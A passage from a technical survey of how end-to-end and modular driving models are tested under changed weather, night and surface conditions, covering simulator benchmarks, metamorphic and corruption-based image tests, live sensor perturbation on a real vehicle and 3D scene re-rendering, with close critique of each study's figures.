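| Modular system | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

New weather made little difference to the imitation network's success rate, but a new town more than halved it. *CARLA* attributes this to the training data, which had four weathers but only one town. The modular system gained 12 points in new weather because its perception software worked better in the two test weathers. "New weather" in this benchmark means weather absent from training, which is not always harder. The benchmark's six weathers do not include night conditions.

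On the simplest task, driving straight along an empty street, the modular system succeeded in 98% of runs in training conditions, 100% in new weather and 92% in the new town. With both changes it succeeded in 50%, far below the 94% expected from adding the two separate effects. The researchers explain that the perception software failed systematically when complex weather coincided with unfamiliar surroundings. But on navigation without traffic, the same system succeeded in 80% of runs in training conditions, 94% in new weather and 24% in the new town. With both changes it succeeded in 47%, slightly above the 38% expected from adding the effects.

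The paper reports 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set. A figure such as 98% cannot come from 25 episodes, so the results must pool more. With 50 episodes, a success rate of 82% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a modest effect of weather could go undetected.

### The NoCrash benchmark

The NoCrash benchmark by Codevilla and colleagues is stricter than the 2017 tests because any collision above a fixed strength ends the run as a failure. It uses 25 pairs of start and goal positions in each town, with no, regular or dense traffic.

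Its training weathers are clear noon, noon after rain, heavy rain at noon and clear sunset. The test weathers are sunset after rain and soft rain at sunset. The models had thus seen rain, wet roads and low sun in training, but never low sun together with rain or a wet road. Codevilla and colleagues' own network, CILRS, learned by imitation and also had to predict the vehicle's speed from the image. In the training town it achieved these success rates:

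| | Training weather | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic | 97% | 96% |
| Regular traffic | 83% | 77% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 47% |

Dense traffic lowered the network's score by 55 points, far more than the weather did. One of the older models in the comparison lost at least 20 points in new weather on empty streets, but the paper lists this result under different model names in two places.

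Success rates were similar in the new weather, but the types of failure changed. In dense traffic, collisions with pedestrians fell from 24% of runs to 12%, while collisions with vehicles rose from 18% to 26%. In regular traffic, collisions with vehicles rose from 8% to 17%. A developer who looked only at the success rate in dense traffic, which rose by 5 points, would miss the increase in vehicle collisions.

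The effect of the weather also depended on how much training data the network had. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on 10 hours of driving and again on 100 hours. On the empty streets of the new town, the change to new weather raised the 10-hour version's success rate from 66% to 91% and lowered the 100-hour version's from 72% to 55%. The 100-hour version ran out of time in 42% of runs instead of 8%, but it did not crash more often. Codevilla and colleagues had found that networks trained on more data stop and fail to start again more often, because a stationary car in the training data usually remains stationary.

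NoCrash comes close to a matched comparison because the start and goal positions in a town are the same in every weather. But the paper reports totals for two groups of weathers, not results for each route, so readers cannot count the routes that failed only in the new weather. The groups also differ in both sun height and rain.

Models soon scored highly on both benchmarks. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) trained a camera-based network to imitate another network that had access to the simulator's internal data. The camera-based network succeeded on every route of the 2017 benchmark in the new town and new weather, and on at least 85% of NoCrash routes in every condition. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports less favourable NoCrash results for the same method. In the training town, its success rates from no traffic to dense traffic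 were 89%, 87% and 75% in training weather, and 60%, 60% and 54% in new weather. Different simulator versions or training data might explain the gap. Either way, the same method's sensitivity to weather can vary from one experiment to the next.

### Five factors in VISTA

Mallak and Maalouf varied more factors than the CARLA benchmarks did, and they included night. Their simulator, VISTA, shifts the view in its recorded drives to fit the ego vehicle's new position, so the images look like real roads. They describe each environment by five factors:

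- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- agents: cars or animals

In this study, "scene" means only the type of surroundings. Mallak and Maalouf trained each network under one set of conditions, most often a dry summer day in rural surroundings with cars, then tested it with zero to three of those conditions changed. Each test consists of 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 frames a second, so an episode lasts less than 7 seconds. An episode succeeds if the vehicle completes all 200 steps without a collision, a departure from the road or a similar event.

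These are the average drops in success, compared with each model's result in its training conditions:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Autumn to summer, and day to night | 68.8% |
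| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that light and surroundings matter most, that moderate rain is relatively harmless, and that the effects of combined changes are not additive. A city at night caused a smaller drop in performance than either change alone, while a change of season combined with night caused a much larger one.

The choice of network made a large difference too. Averaged over all changed conditions, a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters, succeeded in 40.4% of cases and a vision transformer (ViT) in 57.2%. The best models put a small transformer on top of a large image network pretrained on internet-scale data, with its weights fixed. They succeeded in 84.0% of cases with features from DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2.

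These comparisons between networks are the soundest part of the study, because every model drove the same routes with the same seeds. However, the BLIP-2 model needed about 2.4 seconds for each decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres, so it can only drive in a simulator that pauses while it computes. The DINO model needed about 40 milliseconds.

### Whether day and night show the same road

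The 31% drop at night can be attributed to darkness only if the day and night runs used the same roads, which the paper does not establish. Its appendix says that the models share route lists and random seeds, so they can be compared with each other under the same conditions, but it does not say whether the day and night tests share routes.

It is harder to assume that the scene stays the same in VISTA, because its images come from recordings. A night test needs a recording made at night unless someone relights the images, and the paper describes no such step. Mallak and Maalouf also kept all training scenes out of the tests with changed conditions. They may have recorded some roads both by day and at night, but they do not say so. They write that all other factors stay matched, but this refers only to the labels. Two drives labelled "rural, summer, dry, cars" may still differ in how sharply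 the road bends.

The results give a further reason for caution. The table below shows the success rates of the BLIP-2 model trained only on rural, dry summer days with cars.

| | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% | 92.1% | not reported |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% | 80.7% |

The model scored 7.9 points lower at night than by day in the countryside, but 24 points higher in the city. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again at night. But the model also scored 20 points higher in the city in daytime rain than in dry daylight, which street lighting cannot explain. Hard shadows might lower its score on dry days, since both rain and night remove them. The dry daytime recordings may also show more difficult streets. Only runs on the same streets in each condition could distinguish between these explanations.

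### What the VISTA averages contain

The five factors allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. The detailed results cover 16, including the original training condition. Of the other 15, five differ from the original training condition by one factor, seven by two and three by three. Mallak and Maalouf report average success rates for the BLIP-2 model of 88.96% with one change, 87.55% with two and 89.82% with three. These averages almost exactly match the means of the entries in their results table, so they appear to include no other conditions.

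The mix of conditions in each group explains why the model seems to recover when a third factor changes. Its two worst results, 60.6% with cars and 63.6% with animals, are both for dry days in the city and fall into the groups with one and two changes. The group with three changes contains two city conditions with rain or darkness and a snowy winter day with animals, on which the model scored 98.7%. Because the averages cover different conditions, their rise does not show that a third change helps.

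The missing combinations also affect the ranking of rain and night. No rural condition has rain, so a model trained only in the countryside is never tested with rain as the only change. The table's only result for rain as a single change comes from a BLIP-2 model that had also trained in the city by day. It scored 93.1%, which is 6.9 points below 100. The published average drop for rain is also 6.9%, so this "average" may be one result from one of the strongest models. The 31.0% drop for night must include much weaker models, because a BLIP-2 model lost only 7.9 points at night. BLIP-2 models therefore had nearly the same measured losses from rain and night, though on different roads and with different training.

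The 81.0% drop for a change from spring to summer combined with night has a similar problem. It has to come from a model trained in spring, so calculating the interaction between season and night would require that model's result on a spring night, which the table does not include. The 31.0% drop for night alone cannot substitute for it because that figure includes models trained in summer. The large joint drop is a real result, but how much of it comes from the interaction is unknown. The 84.6% drop from autumn to spring may rest on even less evidence, because the one autumn-trained network that the paper describes learned from a single recording.

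Mallak and Maalouf recommend training on winter snow to make a network resistant to single changes, because a winter-trained network kept 98% success after one change and a summer-trained one only 65%. However, only one condition in the table differs from the winter one by a single factor, which is animals instead of cars. The summer-trained network was also tested on night and the city.

Performance dropped by an average of 67.4% when the training images were from night and the test images from day, more than twice the drop in the other direction. If darkness caused failures only by removing information from the image, a model trained at night should do at least as well by day. The result suggests that unfamiliar images can be a problem even when they contain more information. However, the three training conditions that the paper compares in detail are all in daylight, and it does not identify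 the night-trained model behind the 67.4% figure. The two drops may therefore come from different models as well as different roads.

No condition in the table combines night with rain or snow. Snow appears only in winter, so their effects cannot be separated. The seven-second episodes are long enough to test whether a model keeps to its lane, but not whether it can complete a long route with junctions and traffic lights.

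### Benchmarks that change the weather between routes

Bench2Drive is the dominant benchmark for closed-loop tests of end-to-end models, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). It includes a wide range of weather, but each route has only one weather condition. Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Bench2Drive*, 2024) built 44 traffic situations, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing, each with five routes of about 150 metres that differ in town and weather. If a model handles a pedestrian crossing in sunshine in one town but fails in fog in another, the cause could be the fog, the town or the road layout.

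Grouping the 220 routes by weather can suggest a weather worth testing, but it cannot measure that weather's effect. The training clips have 23 weathers, and if the test routes are spread evenly over the same 23, each weather has nine or ten routes. With ten routes and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The routes in each group also contain different traffic situations.

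Low success rates also make the effect of conditions such as fog harder to measure, because they have little room to fall. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the well-known end-to-end models UniAD and VAD succeeded on about 10% of routes, and the best model on 31%. The driving score can show a larger drop. Bench2Drive's comfort score, however, may mislead. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between this score and the time a vehicle stood still, so a model that stopped in fog could appear to drive more comfortably there. They propose a version based on distance, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

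An older set of CARLA routes, Longest6, distributes conditions more systematically. *MeanFuser* (2026) describes it as having 36 routes averaging 1,500 metres, with six weather conditions and six times of day. That is just enough routes for every combination of weather and time to appear once. This balance makes the overall score less dependent on any one condition, but six routes per time of day are too few to compare noon with night precisely.

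For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) filmed 15 Beijing intersections with roadside cameras for over 100 hours, rebuilt the intersections in CARLA and selected 800 traffic scenarios. They took the weather and light at the time of each recording from a weather service. The same intersection can therefore appear in several conditions, which removes some of the differences between places. The traffic still differs systematically, because rush hour and late night have different numbers of vehicles as well as different light.

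In *DriveE2E*, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. This makes the traffic exactly repeatable but less realistic. If a model sensibly slows down in fog, the car behind it will not brake and may hit it. The recorded drivers also behave as they did in the original conditions, so when a noon recording is simulated at night, they still drive as if it were noon.

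Both benchmarks could still be used for matched tests. A tester could keep the routes and traffic and change only the weather assigned to each run. UniAD took 103 seconds per scenario in Yu and colleagues' tests. At that speed, repeating all 200 validation scenarios at night would take less than six hours.

Most tests of vision-language driving models use the same mixed conditions. *SimLingo* (2025) tests such a model on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and on CARLA's secret leaderboard routes, where the weather also varies. *BEVDriver* (2025), which uses a language model to plan the path, keeps three conditions out of training: soft rain at noon, soft rain at sunset and hard rain at night. Its evaluation includes weather and times of day that the model has not seen. But all three held-out conditions include rain, so a low score in them would not show whether darkness, rain or unfamiliarity caused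 it.

### Matched pairs and weather sweeps since 2025

Two benchmarks from 2026 use matched pairs to study something other than the weather. *Fail2Drive* (2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair has a standard traffic situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, with the same road, starting positions and traffic goals. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests vision-language models that receive warnings about hazards, has 120 pairs. Both routes in a pair share one of five conditions, none of them full night: clear day, cloudy day, wet day, light rain or dusk. This keeps weather from distorting the comparison within a pair, but because each condition has its own 24 pairs, the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of weather.

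*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the closest counterpart for weather. It trained reinforcement-learning agents on a simulated highway at clear noon, then tested them on the same highway in five other conditions. The table shows the average distance they drove without a collision as a share of the distance at clear noon, calculated from the published figures.

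| Method | Wet noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 99% | 65% |
| SVEA | 119% | 90% |
| SGQN | 77% | 66% |
| SCPL | 88% | 69% |

All four methods did worse in hard rain, but a wet road alone had no consistent effect. SVEA lost the smallest share of its score in hard rain, yet covered the shortest distance there because it had started from the lowest score. SCPL, the paper's own method, drove farthest in every condition in the table. The results vary widely. SCPL's distance in hard rain was 442 with a spread of ±199, from three training runs and ten episodes per weather condition. The tests included slippery surfaces as well as visible rain, so the losses may come from the changed images, the reduced grip or both.

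*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) compares driving in the same weather with and without a module that adds thermal information to the camera image. The researchers used a CILRS network trained on ordinary camera images and did not retrain it. They tested it in heavy fog and in night glare, in its training town and in an unfamiliar one, and report that the module made driving safer in all four combinations. Since the driving network stayed the same, poor images must have caused some of the failures. The result depends on simulated thermal data, and the researchers leave tests with real thermal sensors to future work.

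*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests object detection over a finer grid of conditions. It varies fog density and sun height together in CARLA and maps the sensitivity of the detector YOLOv8 at each combination. Dense fog, low light and objects that partly hid one another degraded detection most. Such a map can show where one factor worsens the effect of another, which a single comparison of a clear day with a foggy day cannot. But the test measures detection rather than driving, and a missed car affects driving only if the vehicle needed to react to it.

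The most careful separation of factors is in *VLM-CASE*, which drives fixed routes of 350 and 1,000 metres at three speeds each. It divides 66 scenarios into three groups:

- In 18 scenarios without a vehicle ahead, only the road surface changes, between dry, wet and snow.
- In 30 scenarios behind a vehicle at constant speed, only visibility changes, between clear day, fog and night with strong, partial or no lighting.
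- In 18 scenarios the vehicle ahead brakes, and both grip and visibility get worse.

The first group can reveal that the car loses control on a slippery bend even when the camera works well, and the second that it follows too closely for the visibility even when the tyres grip. The third is closer to real bad weather, where poor grip and poor visibility occur together. However, it cannot replace a full factorial design, because the vehicle ahead brakes only in this group, and comparing it with the other two would mix the effects of traffic and weather. To measure the interaction between grip and visibility, the tester would need to repeat the same braking manoeuvre with each factor worsened alone.

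## Adding weather and darkness to sensor data

Testers can also record a real drive and use software to add rain, fog or darkness to the camera images or lidar scans, which is cheaper than simulating the road. The original and altered versions show the same road, buildings and traffic. The value of the test depends on how closely the added effects resemble real weather and darkness.

### The metamorphic test

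Software testers normally compare a program's output with a known correct answer. For a driving model, someone would have to write down the right steering angle for every image, although a whole range of angles is usually safe. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the sine of −37 degrees the same value with the opposite sign. For a driving model, the usual relation is that a change in the weather should leave the steering almost unchanged:

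|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here x is an image, T adds the rain, f gives the steering angle and ε is the tolerance. A difference in steering angle larger than ε counts as a fault.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. The networks had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online school. Tian and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, shifted and rotated them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. They also searched for combinations of changes that activated additional neurons, to test more of each network.

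Their rule compares the model with the human driver who recorded the route:

(human angle − angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. With λ at 5, they counted 6,339 faults, of which 4,448 came from fog and 741 from rain. They then looked through the images and judged 130 of the faults to be false alarms.

This tolerance is wide. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's error as 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so its tolerance is √0.3, or about 14 degrees. Epoch has an error of 0.10 and a tolerance of about 18 degrees. Because a less accurate model gets a larger tolerance, the fault counts of different models are hard to compare.

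The comparison between fog and rain also depends on λ:

| λ | Faults in fog | Faults in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

Fog caused about 1.5 times as many faults as rain under the strictest rule and 44 times as many under the loosest, but these results do not show that fog is generally harder than rain. Rambo accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog faults at λ = 5, while Chauffeur had 650 faults in rain and 201 in fog.

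Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on two-thirds of the foggy and rainy images. Its error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the training and test images were made from the same recording with the same filters, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

### Generated snow and rain

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the fog in DeepTest looks like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture, and the rain like lines drawn over a dry one. In real rain, the camera gets wet and the image blurs. A simple filter cannot reproduce snow, which changes the road and the trees in different ways. They argued that if the images are unrealistic, a tester cannot tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the test.

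The method uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The training data were clear-weather Udacity recordings, plus 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos. The method learns a shared internal description of clear and bad-weather images, which it uses to produce a snowy or rainy version of a clear frame. It does not need pictures of the same road in both conditions.

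Zhang and colleagues compared each network's steering on the original and converted frames. The table shows the number of frames where the steering differed by more than 10 or 40 degrees.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

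All of Autumn's rain faults exceeded 40 degrees, which looks more like a complete breakdown than a gradual loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Flicker is another possible cause. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so the texture of the rain or snow may jump between frames, which could disrupt Autumn's calculation of movement. Re-rendering a whole recorded scene can reduce the flicker. Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their images by eye, so their own objection to DeepTest still partly applies to DeepRoad.

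### When the right action changes

Both studies tested only steering, for which the relation is reasonable because a road bends the same way in any weather. The relation does not hold for speed. By the braking formula given earlier, if water lowers the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5, a driver has to slow from 50 to about 40 km/h to keep the same braking distance. A test that requires unchanged speed would wrongly fail a model that slows down on a wet road.

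Some newer tests require the vehicle to slow down instead. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes relations under which the ego vehicle should slow down when day changes to night or sunshine to rain. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive such relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation specifies a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. An image-editing network then makes the change in a recorded frame, a video generator turns the edited frame into a short clip, and six driving models predict steering and speed for the clip.

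Only 41% of the generated German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic checks and were usable. Most of the others failed because the edited image did not show the intended change. The six models violated the relations in 9% to 28% of tests, depending on the model and the country. These rates include tests that added pedestrians or traffic lights as well as tests that changed the weather, so they are not failure rates for rain or night.

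Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 of the tests. The drivers agreed with the automatic verdict in 66.2% of cases. They thought the model behaved reasonably in about a third of the cases the test counted as violations. In one of these, the model kept its speed when the editor added snow, and the drivers thought this was safe enough.

A test that requires a model to slow down must also specify by how much. Liang and colleagues based their threshold on the spread of the six models' predictions, which is not directly related to grip or visibility. A model that stopped in the middle of the road would meet it. A more useful test would use a safe range of speeds calculated from the braking distance and how far the cameras can see.

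### Corruption suites

A corruption suite applies many alterations at several strengths. Common Corruptions, a widely used suite by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, has 15 types, including fog, snow, frost, blur and noise, each with five levels of severity. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a larger library for driving and divides it into three groups. Static alterations change each frame separately. Dynamic ones, such as rain or glare, stay consistent from frame to frame. Attention-guided ones target the parts of the image that most influence the network. These help find weaknesses, but the effects of real weather are not concentrated in those parts.

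Like CARLA's fog settings, the severity levels are not physical units. Level 3 fog may also be much more or less harmful than level 3 noise. Developers therefore need to convert the levels into measurable conditions before using them to set the boundary of an operational design domain.

Simple filters also differ from real conditions in ways that matter for driving:

- **Fog:** A uniform grey layer removes the same share of contrast everywhere, while real fog has a stronger effect at greater distances. With a visibility of 100 metres, the exponential law leaves 74% of the contrast at 10 metres but only 22% at 50 metres. A layer that leaves 50% everywhere makes the nearby kerb too faint and the distant pedestrian too clear. Software can correct this if it knows the distance to the object in each pixel.
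- **Rain:** Streaks drawn on a clear image leave the road dry. The image lacks reflections and spray, and the vehicle keeps its normal grip if the test takes place on a real road.
- **Darkness:** Reducing every pixel to a tenth of its brightness dims a traffic light as much as a pedestrian. On a real night the lamps stay bright, the headlamps light the nearest part of the road, and the image has more grain. A darkened noon image also keeps its midday shadows, and most vehicles in it have their headlamps off.

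*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such alterations predict performance in real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The networks had all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images. The researchers applied the 15 Common Corruptions to other Cityscapes images and compared the networks' scores on these with their scores on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They used severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

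Across the networks, the average score on the altered images had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on real bad-weather images. The results for individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that two scores have in common, is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. A picture of frost laid over the image predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a high correlation does not require a realistic image. Some networks may also be better than others in most conditions, which would produce a correlation too.

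*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this comparison in a larger benchmark and again finds a strong correlation for the average. Such results support using a suite to choose between networks, but they do not show that a network loses as much accuracy in synthetic weather as in real weather. They also measure how accurately networks label pixels, not driving performance.

### Altering the sensor data of a moving car

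In a closed-loop test, the software has to alter each image while the vehicle is driving. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) did this in two simulators with an earlier version of the PerturbationDrive library. Lambertenghi and colleagues extended the library to lidar and used it on the real Volkswagen Passat described earlier. They tested 72 alterations, 41 for the camera and 31 for lidar.

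Two different systems drove the car. One was a small end-to-end network modelled on DAVE-2, a steering network that Nvidia presented in 2016. It had learned from 150 drives along the test street and controlled only the steering. The other, Autoware Mini, is a modular system that groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them with the help of a map. The tests had three stages:

1. **Recordings (298 runs):** The researchers altered a 128-second recording made in cloudy weather and compared each system's output with its output on the original data. They used five severity levels for each camera alteration and three for each lidar alteration, which gives 41 × 5 + 31 × 3 = 298 combinations.
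2. **The vehicle's computers (298 runs):** They replayed the recording on the car's own hardware to find out which alterations were fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a lidar scan.
3. **The street (119 runs):** They altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along parts of a 450-metre public street. The street has three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane.

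A further 30 runs tested a retrained version of the camera network in real conditions.

On the street, the researchers started with the highest severity and moved down one level after each failure, stopping at the first success. With artificial sun glare, for example, the car failed at levels 5, 4 and 3 and succeeded at level 2, so they did not need to test level 1. This procedure saves time on the road and finds the failure threshold, if higher levels are always harder.

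In the recorded data, the camera network's error rose steadily with severity for only 32 alterations. With a filter that draws the edges of objects, the error fell as severity increased. The car passed at level 5 with this filter, so the researchers never drove it at the lower levels, where the network's error had been higher. They also made only enough runs for about one drive per setting, which is too few to tell a real threshold from random variation between runs.

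### Offline error and failures on the street

The table compares the offline error under several camera alterations with the result on the street. The offline error is the mean squared difference in steering, averaged over all five levels. The angles are the square roots of these errors, converted to degrees at the steering wheel.

| Alteration | Offline error | As an angle | Result on the street |
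|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 93° | Unstable at the start at levels 2 to 5, passed at level 1 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 65° | Understeered at levels 3 to 5, passed at level 2 |
| Falling rain | 1.26 | 64° | Too slow to run live |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 51° | Passed at level 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 43° | Understeered at level 5, passed at level 4 |
| Fog | 0.48 | 40° | Too slow to run live |
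| Smoke | 0.40 | 36° | Unstable at the start at level 5, passed at level 4 |
| Snow | 0.21 | 26° | Passed at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 18° | Collided at level 5, passed at level 4 |

The car finished its route with the strongest raindrops but collided when the images were passed through the high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, even though the filter had a much smaller offline error than the raindrops. The filter's error hardly changed across severity levels, so it did not indicate that the car would pass at level 4 and collide at level 5. Sun glare was harmful in both tests. At each of the three highest levels, the car turned too little in a bend about halfway through the route and drifted outward.

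Offline error gave some indication of failure rate across the camera settings. The two had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that both put the settings in the same order. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five settings with the largest offline errors were among the five with the highest failure rates. This comparison is less informative because a setting driven once has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, so many settings tie for the highest rate and the choice of five among them is largely arbitrary.

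Codevilla, López and colleagues found a similar gap in CARLA before they developed NoCrash, and reported it in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 driving models and compared each model's prediction errors with how well it drove. Two models with the same average error could drive very differently. The researchers explain that random errors in both directions may only make a vehicle sway slightly, while a steady error in one direction eventually causes a crash.

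A simple calculation shows how small a steady error can be. If the front wheels point slightly to one side of the correct direction, the sideways drift after t seconds is approximately

drift = v² δ t² / (2L)

where v is the speed, δ the error in the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the front and rear axles. At 20 km/h, a steady error of 1 degree moves a car with L = 2.8 metres about 0.9 metres sideways in three seconds. In a car whose steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, this corresponds to a mean squared error of only 0.07, less than the figure for the high-pass filter. An error of the same size that changed direction with every frame would have almost no effect on the car's path.

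The formula assumes that the model does not correct the drift. A good model steers back, but an open-loop test cannot measure this because the recorded camera stays on the human driver's path. Codevilla and colleagues predicted driving performance better by adding up errors over time, weighting them by speed, and including images from side-facing cameras. The correlation between their best offline measures and driving performance was more than 60% higher than for mean squared error.

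### Lidar failures and the limits of live weather

The lidar system showed a similar mismatch. With one type of random noise added, it still detected an average of 94% of the objects it had found in the original recording, but on the street the car failed after 10% of the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections. Even one such gap may cause a collision if it occurs at the wrong moment, but an average over the whole drive hides it.

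Computing time restricted the choice of weather. The most detailed lidar snow simulation took about 36 seconds per scan, 180 times the limit. For live tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote faster approximations of snow, rain and fog. These remove points at random, more often at greater distances, and add false points near the car. The system failed at all three levels of both the approximate fog and rain.

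These failures may overstate the danger of real weather. On the recording, the fast fog model left an average of 77% of the detections, while two more detailed fog models left 88% and 95%. The fast rain model left 91%, and the detailed one left 96%. The driving tests did not use the detailed models, so they cannot show whether the system would also have failed with them.

Five camera alterations, including fog and falling rain, were also too slow, so the camera results do not cover two of the conditions that matter most for a weather test. During the live alterations, the tyres were still on the real road surface and the speed was fixed. The tests could show that poor images disturbed the steering, but not whether the model would slow down or brake in time.

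### Training on altered images and driving in real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues next retrained the camera network. They added one altered copy of each training image, with the type and severity chosen at random, which roughly doubled the amount of data. They then drove the original and retrained networks along the full street three times each in five conditions. This time the disturbances were real:

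| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low or glaring sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network completed one of 12 drives in the four difficult conditions, and the retrained network completed all 12. In sunlight, the original network collided every time, twice before it had covered 15% of the route. Heavy cloud also appears in the procedure, but not as a separate condition in the results. The retrained network was slightly better in normal conditions too, with smoother steering and an average distance from the reference path of 1.02, compared with 1.18 for the original.

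A difference of 12 to 1 is unlikely to be run-to-run noise, especially since the researchers alternated between the two networks. But the artificial rain and glare may not have caused it, because the added images also contained false colours, zigzag patterns and other changes unrelated to weather. The study did not test a network retrained only on these other changes, or one retrained only on the weather effects. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more than realism.

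The original network passed with artificial raindrops at the highest level, but with real raindrops it failed on all three drives, after 35% to 61% of the route. The two tests are not a matched comparison, because the real one used a longer route and the light and parked cars may have differed. Still, a developer who relied on the artificial test would have concluded that raindrops were harmless to this network.

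The researchers tested both networks on a street the networks had trained on, although the training drives were in autumn and the tests in winter. DAVE-2 is also much simpler than current end-to-end models, which often use several cameras and plan a path instead of predicting a single steering angle. The size of the improvement may therefore differ on an unfamiliar street or with a larger model.

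## Recorded scenes rendered again in other conditions

Re-rendering software takes a recorded drive and produces new sensor data for the same scene in other light or weather, replacing the whole image rather than filtering it. One method is to reconstruct the street as a three-dimensional model, then add rain or change the light in that model. Another is to use a world model (a neural network that produces driving video) to generate the scene from a description of the road, traffic and weather. Both methods can accidentally move a pedestrian or erase a lane marking, in which case the original and re-rendered runs no longer differ only in light or weather.

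### From a recording to a 3D scene

Many recent reconstructions use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as very many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, shape, colour and opacity. To render an image, the software sorts the Gaussians by distance and blends them from front to back. It adjusts their properties until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then show the street from positions where the recording car never was, as a closed-loop test requires. VISTA, described earlier, instead shifts the recorded images to fit the new viewpoint.

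The basic method assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so traffic needs separate treatment. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, proceed in four steps:

1. A segmentation network masks the moving objects in the recording, and the software fits Gaussians to the remaining background. This takes about 45 minutes for 200 frames.
2. The simulator adds vehicles from a library of 20 separate models, which it can place and move freely.
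3. A map of the lanes aligns each vehicle's path with the road, and the height of the nearby Gaussians sets its wheels on the ground.
4. Each vehicle takes on the light of the background around it and receives a shadow on the road.

The fourth step is needed because a car model retains the lighting of the place where the car was photographed. Without this step, the largest colour error on the inserted vehicles, measured as the angle between the rendered and true colours, rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees.

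### Rain with a measured rate

*GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets rain in millimetres per hour, from 0 to 13, whereas CARLA's rain setting has no physical unit. *GSRAIN* adds the rain to reconstructed streets in two parts.

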